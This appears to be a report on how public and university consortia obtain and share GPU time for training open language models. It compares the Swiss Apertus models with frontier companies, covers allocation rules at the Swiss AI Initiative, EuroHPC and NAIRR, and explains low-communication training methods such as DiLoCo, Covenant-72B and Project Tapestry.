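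People who download Apertus 1.5 benefit from the post-training as much as from the logged stages, because a model that has only been pretrained is hard to use. It would therefore be unfair to call the 7 million hours waste. Reinforcement learning may also have used many hours for relatively little arithmetic, because the model spends much of that stage writing answers one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in reinforcement learning is at most 20 per cent, and possibly far lower. The 22 per cent that went into logged pretraining is therefore a minimum for the share that shaped the finished models.

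The logged hours were also less productive than those of the first Apertus. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 750,000 hours per trillion tokens, compared with a reported 400,000 for its predecessor and 590,000 under the 90-day plan. The new model was trained on longer passages and had a larger vocabulary, so each token required more computation. Frequent interruptions also split the longest stage's 463 hours of running time into 65 pieces averaging about seven hours each. Starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures reduced its overall pace by about 30 per cent.

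Some of the disruption came from sharing a public machine. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another user needed all of Alps, so the Apertus team could train only on nights and weekends. A company that rents a dedicated cluster would not normally have this problem, but it would pay for the cluster even when its researchers were not ready to use it.

Companies also spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These estimates include post-training, which the 2 million hours for Apertus 1.5 do not, so the Swiss project probably put a larger share of its resources into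 the finished models than any of the three companies did. But the comparison is loose, because the company figures measure spending rather than hours, cover many models and rest on uncertain estimates of each model's training.

A planner could use the Swiss and BigScience shares, 22 to 31 per cent, as a rough range. Ten million hours would then leave 2.2 to 3.1 million for the final run, about a quarter to a third of what the 90-day plan for Apertus 70B requires. This range is probably too low for a large model, since the compute used for experiments need not grow in proportion to the final run. Still, it suggests that a consortium hoping to build a model like Apertus 70B should ask for well over 10 million hours.

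A pledge goes further if the work builds on an existing model. The Apertus team did this, and the larger model's main stages in 2026 took a quarter of the hours reported for its original training. Learning from experiments others have already done also helps. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a smaller share on exploration for this reason, but their evidence is mixed. MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not, and without its video models MiniMax's share would fall to around 12 per cent.

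MiniMax may also have saved money in a way that is harder for a consortium to copy. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to use in training. The Apertus team could not easily do the same because it excludes data with restrictive licences. It can, however, learn from what other open projects publish about their failures as well as their successes, and its own releases save later groups some work.

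### Compared with the largest developers

Apertus 70B is similar in scale to a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 70B took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than Apertus took. Meta released its model 17 months earlier.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 74 times as much computation as Apertus 70B. At Apertus's reported rate, the run would take 445 million GPU hours, or nearly five years on all 10,752 chips in Alps with no other work running. Companies often keep the size of their runs secret, and the estimate is no longer recent. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would be several times bigger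 than Grok 4's.

On these figures, the AI Alliance's 10,000 GPU-years, if they are ever delivered, would cover a fifth of Grok 4's training. The Genesis Mission has no plan to train such a model, and its credits could cover that training two or three times over only if every supplier gave chip time, the government devoted all of it to one model, and somebody put the chips in one place.

A single run is also a small part of what a leading company does in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five developers in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which has about the same peak speed as a chip in Alps. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory just under 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly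 xAI) 615,000. The margins of error are large. DeepMind's true figure, for instance, could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

About half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. Its fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year and averaged around 900,000. Half of that over a full year is roughly 3.9 billion GPU hours, or 200 to 400 times the 10 to 20 million hours that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute in the same year. Even the AI Alliance's target would be only about a forty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

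No plausible difference in efficiency between OpenAI and a consortium would close a gap of that size. OpenAI's researchers surely leave some chips idle or run experiments that come to nothing, and Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, but a consortium has the same problem.

The consortia compare much more favorably with smaller companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over the year to September 2025, including about $32 million on final runs. At Denain and Wu's prices, the full $141 million would buy 47 to 94 million GPU hours, or between two and nine times the Swiss pool for 2025. The Swiss pool would have cost $15 million to $60 million at the same prices, so a consortium of that size could match the final runs of a commercial developer such as MiniMax if it could avoid most of the experimentation. But the Swiss pool also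 has to support research in many other fields, so only part of it can go to a language model.

### How a fixed pledge loses ground

Consortia usually announce a fixed amount, while the companies they compare themselves with keep adding chips. Suppose that the amount of new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold each year. A pledge that stays the same is then worth 1/2.5 of its original relative size after one year, 1/6.25 after two, and 1/15.6, or about a sixteenth, after three. The general formula is

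relative size = 1 ÷ (yearly growth)^(number of years).

A growth rate of 2.5 is cautious compared with those of the leading companies. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and frontier training runs have grown even faster.

| Yearly growth | Relative size after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 4-fold, like OpenAI's capacity | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
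| 5-fold, like frontier training runs | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

The Swiss initiative, for example, announced its first 10 million hours in December 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the time, 103,000 H100-equivalents, implied about 900 million hours a year, so the pledge equalled 1.1 per cent of OpenAI's yearly capacity. By the end of 2025 that capacity had reached about 15 billion hours, and 10 million hours was less than 0.07 per cent of it. Even 20 million hours, the top of the range for that year, would be only 0.13 per cent.

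A pledge of 10 million hours would have to rise to 25 million after one year, 63 million after two and 156 million after three to keep up with 2.5-fold annual growth. Alps can supply only about 94 million hours a year, and scientists in other fields need most of them. Keeping pace would therefore require buying new machines, because reallocating time on Alps would not be enough.

How much training a pledge provides depends partly on its form. An hour on a fixed machine provides the same amount of arithmetic each time, apart from improvements in software. A share of a national computing centre would provide more whenever the centre replaced its chips. For example, an hour on Alps's GH200s does roughly three times as much as an hour on BLOOM's A100s. But public supercomputers normally run for several years before being replaced, so the compute from a share increases in occasional jumps, while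 the companies expand every few months. A cash pledge buys more compute as prices fall, provided the consortium doesn't spend it all at the start.

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can usefully last only so long, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Reaching that limit could slow the growth of companies' training compute after 2027, unless they make up for it with more chips. Spending is still rising, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The limit on run length also applies to a consortium that tries to compensate for a small machine by training for years.

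Better algorithms partly offset the erosion. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute, for example by choosing training text more carefully or changing a model's internal design. An online overview, *Compute & Hardware*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Other estimates it lists range from 2.7-fold to 6-fold progress a year, so the rate is uncertain.

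If compute requirements halve every eight months, they fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. A fixed pledge of 10 million hours would then train a model as good as one that would need 230 million hours with today's methods. A Swiss hospital that wants a model to summarise medical records would therefore see steady improvement in absolute terms, even if the initiative never received another chip.

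The same discoveries don't necessarily improve the consortium's position relative to the companies, which also read the open literature and have unpublished methods of their own. If both sides improve equally, the difference in chips still determines the ratio between them. A consortium gains ground only when it finds something the companies have missed, or when once-secret ideas reach it faster than the companies can replace them.

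The Apertus team's changes to the design and training method raised efficiency by 30 to 40 per cent in tests on small models, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues. That is valuable for a project with a fixed allocation, but at the general pace of progress, the field makes a gain of this size in only about three to six months. Any company can also adopt the changes, because the team published its methods.

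These rates also give a rough idea of how far behind a fixed pledge leaves a consortium. Grok 4's training took about 74 times as much arithmetic as Apertus 70B's, so the amount needed for a given performance would have to halve a little more than six times to close the gap. At eight months per halving, a run of Apertus's size could match Grok 4's performance after about four years, or between two and a half and just over seven years at the faster and slower ends of the range. The calculation assumes that methods work equally well at small and large scale, and that the consortium can obtain all of them. Neither assumption is certain, because some methods may help only in very large runs, and others depend on expensive reinforcement learning or on data that companies do not share.

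## How the pooled computing time is shared out

A consortium could use ten million GPU hours to train one large model or to run many smaller projects. Most consortia let expert reviewers choose, as science funders do with money. But computing time is harder to share out than money, because nobody can save unused hours for later and a model that gets half the chips it needs may not be worth starting. Many of the rules exist to deal with those two problems.

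### An application to the Swiss AI Initiative

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026) describes two competitions. Groups that need up to 32,000 GPU hours can apply for a small grant at any time, and reviewers consider requests every month. A twice-yearly call for large grants is aimed at projects that need more than 500,000 hours. The full 32,000 hours would keep about seven chips busy for the small grant's six months, which is enough to adapt an existing model. Some projects fall between the two sizes. Training the eight Pythia research models once would take perhaps 45,000 hours on Alps, which is too much for a small grant and far below the usual size of a large one.

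The first step in a large application is a declaration of intent. In spring 2025 it was due a week before the full proposal and contained a provisional title, keywords and a list of the team. Applicants could also say they were looking for more researchers. The organisers wanted early notice because they planned to start evaluating proposals on the day of the deadline and needed to know which fields to find reviewers in.

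The proposal had a five-page limit. Applicants had to describe what they would release and under what licence, and anyone asking for a lot of computing time had to justify the number of hours and include results from a small test on Alps's chips. Without such a test, a team may spend the first weeks of its grant finding out why its software doesn't work on the machine.

International experts from outside the initiative then reviewed the science, and a panel organised by the Swiss National AI Institute assessed the proposals. They considered the strength of the team, the expected impact and whether the work could be finished in a year. The Swiss AI Initiative told applicants that it would judge impact partly by the expected value of the models, data and other open results. For the fourth call, in August and September 2026, EPFL added a separate technical check by two reviewers from CSCS, the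 centre that runs Alps. They look at how ready the project is and how efficiently its software uses the chips. This seems sensible, because an expert in climate science may not notice that a program leaves half its chips idle.

Successful applicants in spring 2025 got the news in early May and could start almost at once. They had a year to use their hours and then had to send the initiative a report. The organisers could also ask them to document their training data, in case an authority or a court later wanted to see it.

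### What the Swiss rules are for

The initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million hours in 2025, but it did not guarantee successful projects their full request. If a panel accepts proposals for 15 million hours and has only 10 million, it can give each project two thirds of its request. This lets more groups take part and limits the damage from inflated requests. But a team that designed its model around 1.2 million hours may then receive 800,000, and would have to redo part of its plan to train a smaller model or use less text.

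Projects also had to use two thirds of their hours in the first six months. Researchers often put off their biggest runs until shortly before a deadline, and if every project did so, Alps would be underused in the autumn and overbooked in the spring. Under the rule, a project with one million hours would use about 152 chips on average in the first half of the year and 76 in the second. This schedule suits a team that has finished its small experiments, but is harder for one that still has to do them before its biggest run.

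Money for staff was much scarcer than computing time. About 2 million francs was available in 2025, and each project could receive up to 1 million, so two projects could have used it all. Applicants had to provide 50 per cent matching funds, and only institutions in the ETH Domain (ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes) could receive the money. Matching lets a small budget support more staff and discourages groups from requesting staff they don't need, but it favours groups that already have money.

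The initiative also offered 48 months of its own engineers' time, equal to four people working for a year. Applicants could ask for specialists in preparing data or scaling up training, and did not have to match the cost. For a good research group with little experience with large machines, a few months of this help may be worth more than extra computing time.

The cash limit has since fallen sharply. On its 2026 submission site, the Swiss AI Initiative allowed applicants to request money for staff and research costs only in exceptional cases. The limit was 200,000 francs, which would pay one or two researchers for a year. The initiative kept the 48 months of engineering help. EPFL's page for the fourth call lists only computing time under funding. The initiative is therefore relying more on universities to pay the people who use its computing time.

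The initiative awarded 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call, EPFL reported when it opened the fourth. That would be enough for 17 projects at 500,000 hours each, but it is slightly less than the 9 million hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 alone. EPFL describes the open calls as an addition to the initiative's core research, so the initiative may not have judged its language model on the same terms as other projects. If so, it made the largest allocation decision, how much computing time to keep for its own model, before outside reviewers saw any proposals.

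### One model or twenty projects

Suppose a panel has 10 million hours on Alps and 48 months of engineers' time. The panel can give all of this to one language model or divide it equally among 20 projects.

| | One model | Each of 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Chips in use | About 4,600 for three months | 57 for a year |
| Engineers' time | 48 months | 2.4 months |
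| Possible model if every hour goes into the final run | 125 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens |
| Possible model if a quarter of the hours do | 30 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens |

The model sizes assume the amount of arithmetic per hour that the Apertus team reported for its first 70-billion-parameter model. The last row leaves hours for experiments, so it is closer to what a team starting from nothing could expect.

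The single model would be much more capable than any of the 20 small ones. Its team could keep four engineers for a year, while each small project would get ten weeks of an engineer's help and would probably repeat much of the others' work in cleaning data and fixing software. But the large model would need more than 40 per cent of Alps for three months, so scientists in other fields would have to wait, and a serious design mistake could waste most of the pledge. BigScience lost its 104-billion-parameter model to such a mistake, although it had enough hours left to train another.

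Twenty projects would spread that risk and reach many more fields. Most wouldn't need to train a model from scratch. The main stages of further training for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took less than half of one share. A medical group could use its hours to train such a model further on clinical text, or to train a small model on scans.

A strict split is less attractive at the beginning than later. If each of the 20 groups gets 500,000 hours from the start, none of them can build the large model the others would like to use. Once somebody has trained a good open model, all 20 can adapt it with little compute. The groups could instead take an open-weight model from a company, which would free all 10 million hours for other work. But they would then depend on the company's choices about data and languages, which the Swiss initiative was founded partly to avoid.

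A panel that favours one large model also has to be confident that it has picked the right team. If it made 20 awards instead, it could be wrong about several and still get useful results.

### Europe's single winner

The European Union has recently chosen to concentrate computing time on a single AI project. EuroHPC, through which the EU and its partner countries buy and share supercomputers, held a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, with proposals due by 13 April 2026. According to Granted, a company that lists grants, the winning project will get up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, the largest allocation yet offered to a European AI project.

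The winner must build a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Apertus. The organisers asked for an efficient design such as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so takes less computing to train. The model must also be open and widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

By setting a minimum size, EuroHPC ruled out splitting the time among 20 small projects before anyone applied. Still, 2.5 per cent is a modest share. The first Swiss pledge was about 11 per cent of Alps's annual capacity, so the Swiss universities committed a far larger share of their one large machine to AI research than EuroHPC is giving its winner. The European project may still get more computation in total, because EuroHPC owns several large machines and the project can use more than one. However,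 moving a training run between machines takes work, and two half-sized reservations are less useful than one big one.

OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres building open language models for the EU's languages, also relies on EuroHPC machines. It is in a harder position than the Apertus team because it has to fit its training around the rules and timetables of centres that serve users across Europe.

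### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, by contrast, spreads its resources among hundreds of groups. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining government-funded supercomputers with gifts from companies and non-profits. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first awards that May.

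Applicants first submit a description of no more than three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources, then decides which machine or service each successful project will use. It can reduce the request or move the project to different equipment. Michael and Middelkoop explained in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) that applicants who want only government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the private suppliers. This is useful because a company on the committee could be working on the same idea.

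Projects last up to 12 months and must publish their results openly. Groups that aren't ready for a full request can apply for a smaller award and get a decision within two weeks. The smaller award gives them up to three months on one machine to measure how much computing time they need.

Reviewers pay close attention to the arithmetic. In one weak example from Michael and Middelkoop, a group asked for 18,000 hours on computers with four chips each, or 72,000 GPU hours, but the earlier experiments it cited as evidence had used only about 500 to 2,000 GPU hours each. The applicants never explained how many experiments they planned. A better request set out 200 training runs and based its estimate on a measured cost of about 500 GPU hours per run. Another successful model for applicants involved no chips at all. A group running a public data service asked for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o,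 based on the number of words its users would send and receive each month. (The monthly cost should have been $1,375 rather than the $1,335 in the example, so even an application rated excellent can contain a slip.)

The pool was small at first compared with the Swiss one. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by Georgetown University's CSET, estimated that the early resources were together about as fast as 5,000 H100 chips. But projects could use them for only about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. That time came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what it took to train the first Apertus 70B. The pilot has grown since, and the NSF has paid for extra chips at the University of Illinois. According to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, two machines there now supply NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100 hours a year. On Alps the same work would take about 900,000 hours,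 less than two large Swiss grants provide.

### Donated hours and unmet demand

Voltage Park, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, promised the pilot one million hours on Nvidia H100s. The gift was about a tenth of the first Swiss pledge and worth perhaps $1.5 million to $3 million. NSF announced that the company's staff would help match researchers to the machines and give them technical support, but set no date by which the hours had to be available or used. Neither that announcement nor NSF's later totals for the whole programme include the number of hours researchers have used, which would be the best measure of the gift.

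By April 2025, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). At most 58 per cent of requests had been approved, though some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision. Dividing Voltage Park's million hours equally among the 350 projects would give each one a single chip for about four months.

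Antypas, who ran the NSF office responsible for the pilot, also reported that 80 per cent of the partners' resources were "engaged and being utilized". This probably means that researchers were making some use of four fifths of the donated services, not that they had used 80 per cent of the hours. Government machines supported 266 projects and companies supported 172, with some projects using both. She listed among the lessons that "consortia may be needed for the largest scales", which suggests that the NSF knew its way of sharing could not provide computing on that scale.

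Waiting times for decisions also hint at pressure. In 2024, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility told applicants in *NAIRR Program* that a request submitted by the 15th of a month would have a decision by the end of that month. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop told applicants to expect a decision within three months. By September 2026, the target was the end of the following month, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

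Donors can also withdraw or narrow what they offer. A slide from September 2025 appears to list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", while those of Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park remained available. A year later Granted listed an Nvidia contribution of at least four multi-chip computers for a month or more per project, so Nvidia's pause may have been temporary. It would still be risky for a researcher to plan a three-year doctorate around these donations.

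Some companies want more say in which projects they support. Under an arrangement called Deep Partnerships, suppliers offer their own resources on their own timetable. The AI Alliance used this arrangement to offer credits on the Mass Open Cloud, a shared academic service, along with software from Red Hat and models from IBM. Applicants had until October 2025 to propose a project and until July 2026 to finish it. IBM's Granite models are open, so researchers can keep using them after the credits run out, but the offer also helps IBM find users for them.

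The pilot has nevertheless continued beyond its original two years. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by its second anniversary. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number of teams and educators served by 1 September 2026 at about 900. On that date, the NSF announced $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money will pay for a single website, user support and coordination between suppliers. These services are needed, but $7 million a year for running them does not buy many chips, so the supply of computing time will still depend on other public budgets and on donors.

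The NSF has also begun to support larger projects. Granted reports that selected teams can access thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips through a partnership with the NSF's largest computing facility. If those teams get the chips for months at a time, NAIRR could make possible training runs that its ordinary awards cannot.

### A market and a regional club

Committees are slow and have to guess which projects will succeed. National Compute, a grid set up in October 2026, shares out computing through a market instead. Scheduling software assigns jobs to available machines across the grid, and customers pay for completed work rather than for hours of chip time.

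Pricing by completed work moves some of the risk from the user to the supplier. When a machine crashes, a customer who rents by the hour may have to pay for the lost time. A supplier paid only for results has a strong reason to prevent such losses. Deciding what counts as a result is simple when a model answers a million questions, but harder when an experiment runs perfectly and disproves the researcher's idea. Somebody still has to pay for the chips that experiment used.

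The grid's 760 megawatts are described as "connected or in sight", so part of that capacity may not be ready to take jobs. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.5 kilowatts, 760 megawatts would run about 500,000 chips, nearly fifty times as many as Alps has. But in a market, capacity goes to customers who can pay, so poorer universities would gain little except perhaps lower prices unless a funder gave them vouchers.

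The Southeast Regional SI (superintelligence) Computing Consortium, which the White House announced on 8 October 2026, is closer to a club whose members intend to build and share large computing systems for research. *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) lists 15 founding universities in ten states, from the University of Kentucky to Texas A&M. Vanderbilt University said in *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) that members would get coordinated access to tools in high demand and could take on projects too large for one campus.

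Albertson (2026) also reported from Arkansas, in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, that the universities have already invested about $1 billion between them. That averages $67 million each, but it is past spending, and none of the three universities said how much of the resulting equipment other members may use or how they would divide the computing time. If they divide it in proportion to what each member contributes, Texas will probably get far more than Mississippi State, and the smaller members may see little benefit in membership. Equal shares would give the largest contributors a reason to leave.

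A common compromise is to reserve some time for the host. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is giving $334 million for Garnet, a system at the University of Illinois due to start in mid-2027. Researchers around the world will be able to use it, but NCSA (2026), the supercomputing centre that will run it, says the university's own researchers will have reserved allocations. The university provides the building and staff, so it can reasonably expect something in return. A southeastern university that hosts a shared machine will probably want reserved time too.

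### Who is left out

Most cases depend on the applicant's employment and are settled before anyone reads a proposal. In spring 2025, at least one scientific leader of a large Swiss project had to hold a permanent or tenure-track post in the ETH Domain, so a professor at the University of Geneva could join a team but not lead one alone. By the fourth call, the organisers had opened leadership to professors and senior researchers at any Swiss public research institution, including people with a doctorate and two years of research experience. This helps younger scientists and universities outside the ETH Domain considerably.

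Companies, by contrast, have lost access. The spring 2025 rules let them apply, but from the second call, in autumn 2025, EPFL listed start-ups, small firms, charities and public administrations as partners that could neither request nor use the resources. A hospital software company can therefore advise a Swiss project and use the model it releases, but cannot train anything on Alps under the grant. NAIRR is somewhat less restrictive, since it accepts start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants.

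Both programmes accept foreign researchers. Swiss projects can include researchers at public institutions abroad, provided that the project leader is in Switzerland. NAIRR users must work for an eligible organisation and be physically in the United States, but most of the machines are open to non-citizens. Some restricted federal facilities are open only to citizens, so two students in the same laboratory may have access to different equipment. A researcher at a public institution in Kenya could join a Swiss project if its leader agreed, but she could not use an American colleague's NAIRR award from Kenya.

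Independent researchers have the most trouble getting computing time. BigScience let anyone in the field join, but NAIRR doesn't accept applications from personal email addresses, so an independent researcher would need to apply through an institution.

Groups without experienced engineers can meet all these conditions and still be turned down. NAIRR's reviewers look for evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, and the Swiss panel wants test results from Alps. Both requirements keep scarce hours from people who would waste them, but researchers can't easily gain experience with large machines without first getting time on one. Small Swiss grants and NAIRR's three-month awards give them a way to start. However, a group that starts with a 32,000-hour grant may lose its best engineer to a company before it can qualify for a 500,000-hour one.

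Money is a further obstacle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the NAIRR Pilot supplied infrastructure but expected applicants to have funding for the research itself already. Swiss cash support is now limited to exceptional cases, so both programmes mostly help groups that can pay their own staff. A poorer laboratory may win the same computing time as a well-funded one but have nobody to run the jobs.

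## Training one model on several members' machines

Ten universities with a million GPU hours each would together have the 10 million hours that the Swiss AI Initiative first had on Alps, enough for one final training run like that of Apertus 70B. The same hours would yield less training on ten separate machines, because chips training one model must exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than the cables inside a supercomputer.

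A consortium may still have good reasons to train across several sites. Public supercomputers mainly serve the countries that paid for them, and some members hold data they aren't allowed to send abroad. Scheduling software such as National Compute's assigns separate jobs to separate machines, so it doesn't help train one model across them.

### What a slow connection costs

In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and each group processes a different part of a batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. The groups average their gradients, apply the same correction to every copy and move on to the next batch. Training a model like Apertus 70B repeats this cycle roughly a million times.

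At two bytes per number, a gradient for 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, about as fast as a good home line, carries an eighth of a gigabyte per second. Sending the gradient would take about 19 minutes, and receiving the averaged gradient would take another 19.

Apertus's 4,096 chips processed about 3 million tokens a second, so a batch of 16 million tokens would take them 5.4 seconds. Ten sites with a tenth of the chips each would finish their shares of the batch in the same time, then wait 37 minutes for the exchange. A million such steps would take about 70 years.

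| Connection speed | Time to send 140 gigabytes | Time spent computing, with an exchange at every step | Time spent computing, with an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 0.2% | 55% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.9 minutes | 2% | 92% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 19% | 99% |

Supercomputing centres often have connections of 100 gigabits per second or more, but an exchange at every step would still leave their chips idle four fifths of the time. The table assumes that the chips stop while the data travel, but developers can avoid some of the waiting by sending one part of the model while the chips work on another. They can also compress the numbers. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the 19 minutes to under five, but makes the numbers less precise.

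### Low-communication training

The last column of the table shows how much a consortium gains by exchanging less often. Most current methods for doing this build on DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces its ideas to federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stay on many separate devices. A round of DiLoCo goes like this:

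1. Every site starts with the same weights, w.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for H steps, often several hundred, and ends up with its own weights, wᵢ.
3. Each site sends its change in weights, dᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The sites, or a coordinator, average the changes from all R sites: d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) ÷ R.
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared weights, and every site receives the result.

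The usual outer update also takes earlier rounds into account:

v(new) = μ × v(old) + d

w(new) = w + η × (d + μ × v(new)).

Here v is a running total of past average changes, μ sets how quickly old changes fade from it, and η sets the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues used 0.9 for μ and 0.7 for η. Suppose one weight starts at 0.500 and two sites move it to 0.520 and 0.540, an average change of 0.030. Because v starts at zero, the first update is 0.7 × (0.030 + 0.9 × 0.030), or about 0.040, and the shared weight becomes 0.540. If later changes are in the same direction, the updates get larger. With μ at zero and η at one, the new model would be the average of the sites' models.

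If each site trains for H steps between exchanges, the number of exchanges falls by a factor of H. But the averaged model gets worse as H grows, because the sites' models drift further apart and more of their changes cancel out. For example, if one site raises a weight by 0.020 and the other lowers it by 0.020, that weight stays the same in the shared model.

DiLoCo also excludes small contributors, because every site has to hold the entire model. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. A member would need at least a dozen of the chips in Alps to take part, so a laboratory with four could not contribute.

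Even with few exchanges, computing an exact average forces every site to wait for the slowest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a looser arrangement in which sites mix their older weights in the background and stop only to mix the latest changes, which leaves their copies of the model slightly different. In the experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned nearly as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. However, the risk of unstable training increases as the mixing gets looser.

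### The largest runs so far

The clearest measurement of the efficiency loss comes from a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, that the company Prime Intellect trained in July 2024 on four groups of chips that exchanged results every 125 steps. According to *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a forum post, the model needed 20 per cent more compute to predict text as well as a comparable model trained on one cluster. At that rate, ten million chip-hours spread over several sites would do as much training as about 8.3 million at one site, before counting any time the chips spent waiting.

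Later research has been more encouraging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* cites evidence that the method behaves predictably as models grow and can match or beat ordinary training with the same compute. But controlled tests usually give every site equal machines and similar text, while consortium members often differ in both.

Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as in the original DiLoCo research. The company had no comparable model trained at a single site, so nobody could measure how much efficiency it lost by training across several sites.

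Covenant-72B, trained in 2025 and 2026, is probably the largest such run with published figures. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes a model with 72 billion parameters and a target of 1.2 trillion training tokens. Its developers used a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate participants they did not need to know or trust. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), an article from the cryptocurrency industry, reports more than 70 participants over the run and about 6,190 rounds of merging.

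The Covenant run needed about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP at its target length. That is a third more than BigScience planned for BLOOM, but only a thirteenth of what Apertus 70B used and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. An average round merged the work of 16.9 participants, or about 135 chips. Although the chips were fast, they would need about two years to repeat the Apertus run at the same level of utilisation. Covenant therefore showed that strangers can train a model of this size over the internet, but not that they can gather enough chips to train it for as long as a supercomputing centre can.

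BlockEden.xyz puts the average number of active participants at 24.4, so on these figures about 30 per cent of them had no update merged in a typical round. This was partly because of a cap of 20 per round. Spare participants may be useful when anyone can drop out without warning, but a public funder would be less willing to pay for results that aren't used.

Covenant-72B's efficiency loss is also unknown. The model scored slightly below its comparison models on two common-sense tests, which its developers attributed to differences in training text and methods rather than to training across the internet. They may be right, but checking would require training the same model on the same text at one site, and few groups would pay for a second 72-billion-parameter run.

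### Project Tapestry's design

Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's joint training project, is meant for a few dozen large institutions rather than a large, changing group of participants. A reference document from Project Tapestry (2026) calls the approach "consortium training". Each institution trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, then sends the change in weights to a central coordinator. The coordinator merges the changes in an outer update that follows DiLoCo and returns an improved model for the next cycle.

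*Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) compared this with the way millions of phones can help improve face recognition without sending anyone's photographs to a server. Tapestry would have tens of sites, each with far more data and computing power than a phone. Its developers call the design "N + 1", meaning one shared model plus a separate version for each of the N members, who can train theirs further on local laws, languages or business records. Members may also give the centre some data to train the shared model.

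Keeping data on each member's own machines protects it only partly. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the gradients of single steps. A weight change accumulated over thousands of steps reveals less about any one example but can still leak some information. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website, a working group on security and privacy is responsible for the problem. A hospital would probably want that group's findings before training on patient records.

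The coordinator also has a lot of power in this arrangement, because it decides which changes enter the shared model. Members who distrust a large AI company would have to trust the coordinator instead. They would have some protection, because each holds a full copy of the latest shared model and could carry on without the others.

### Milestone Zero

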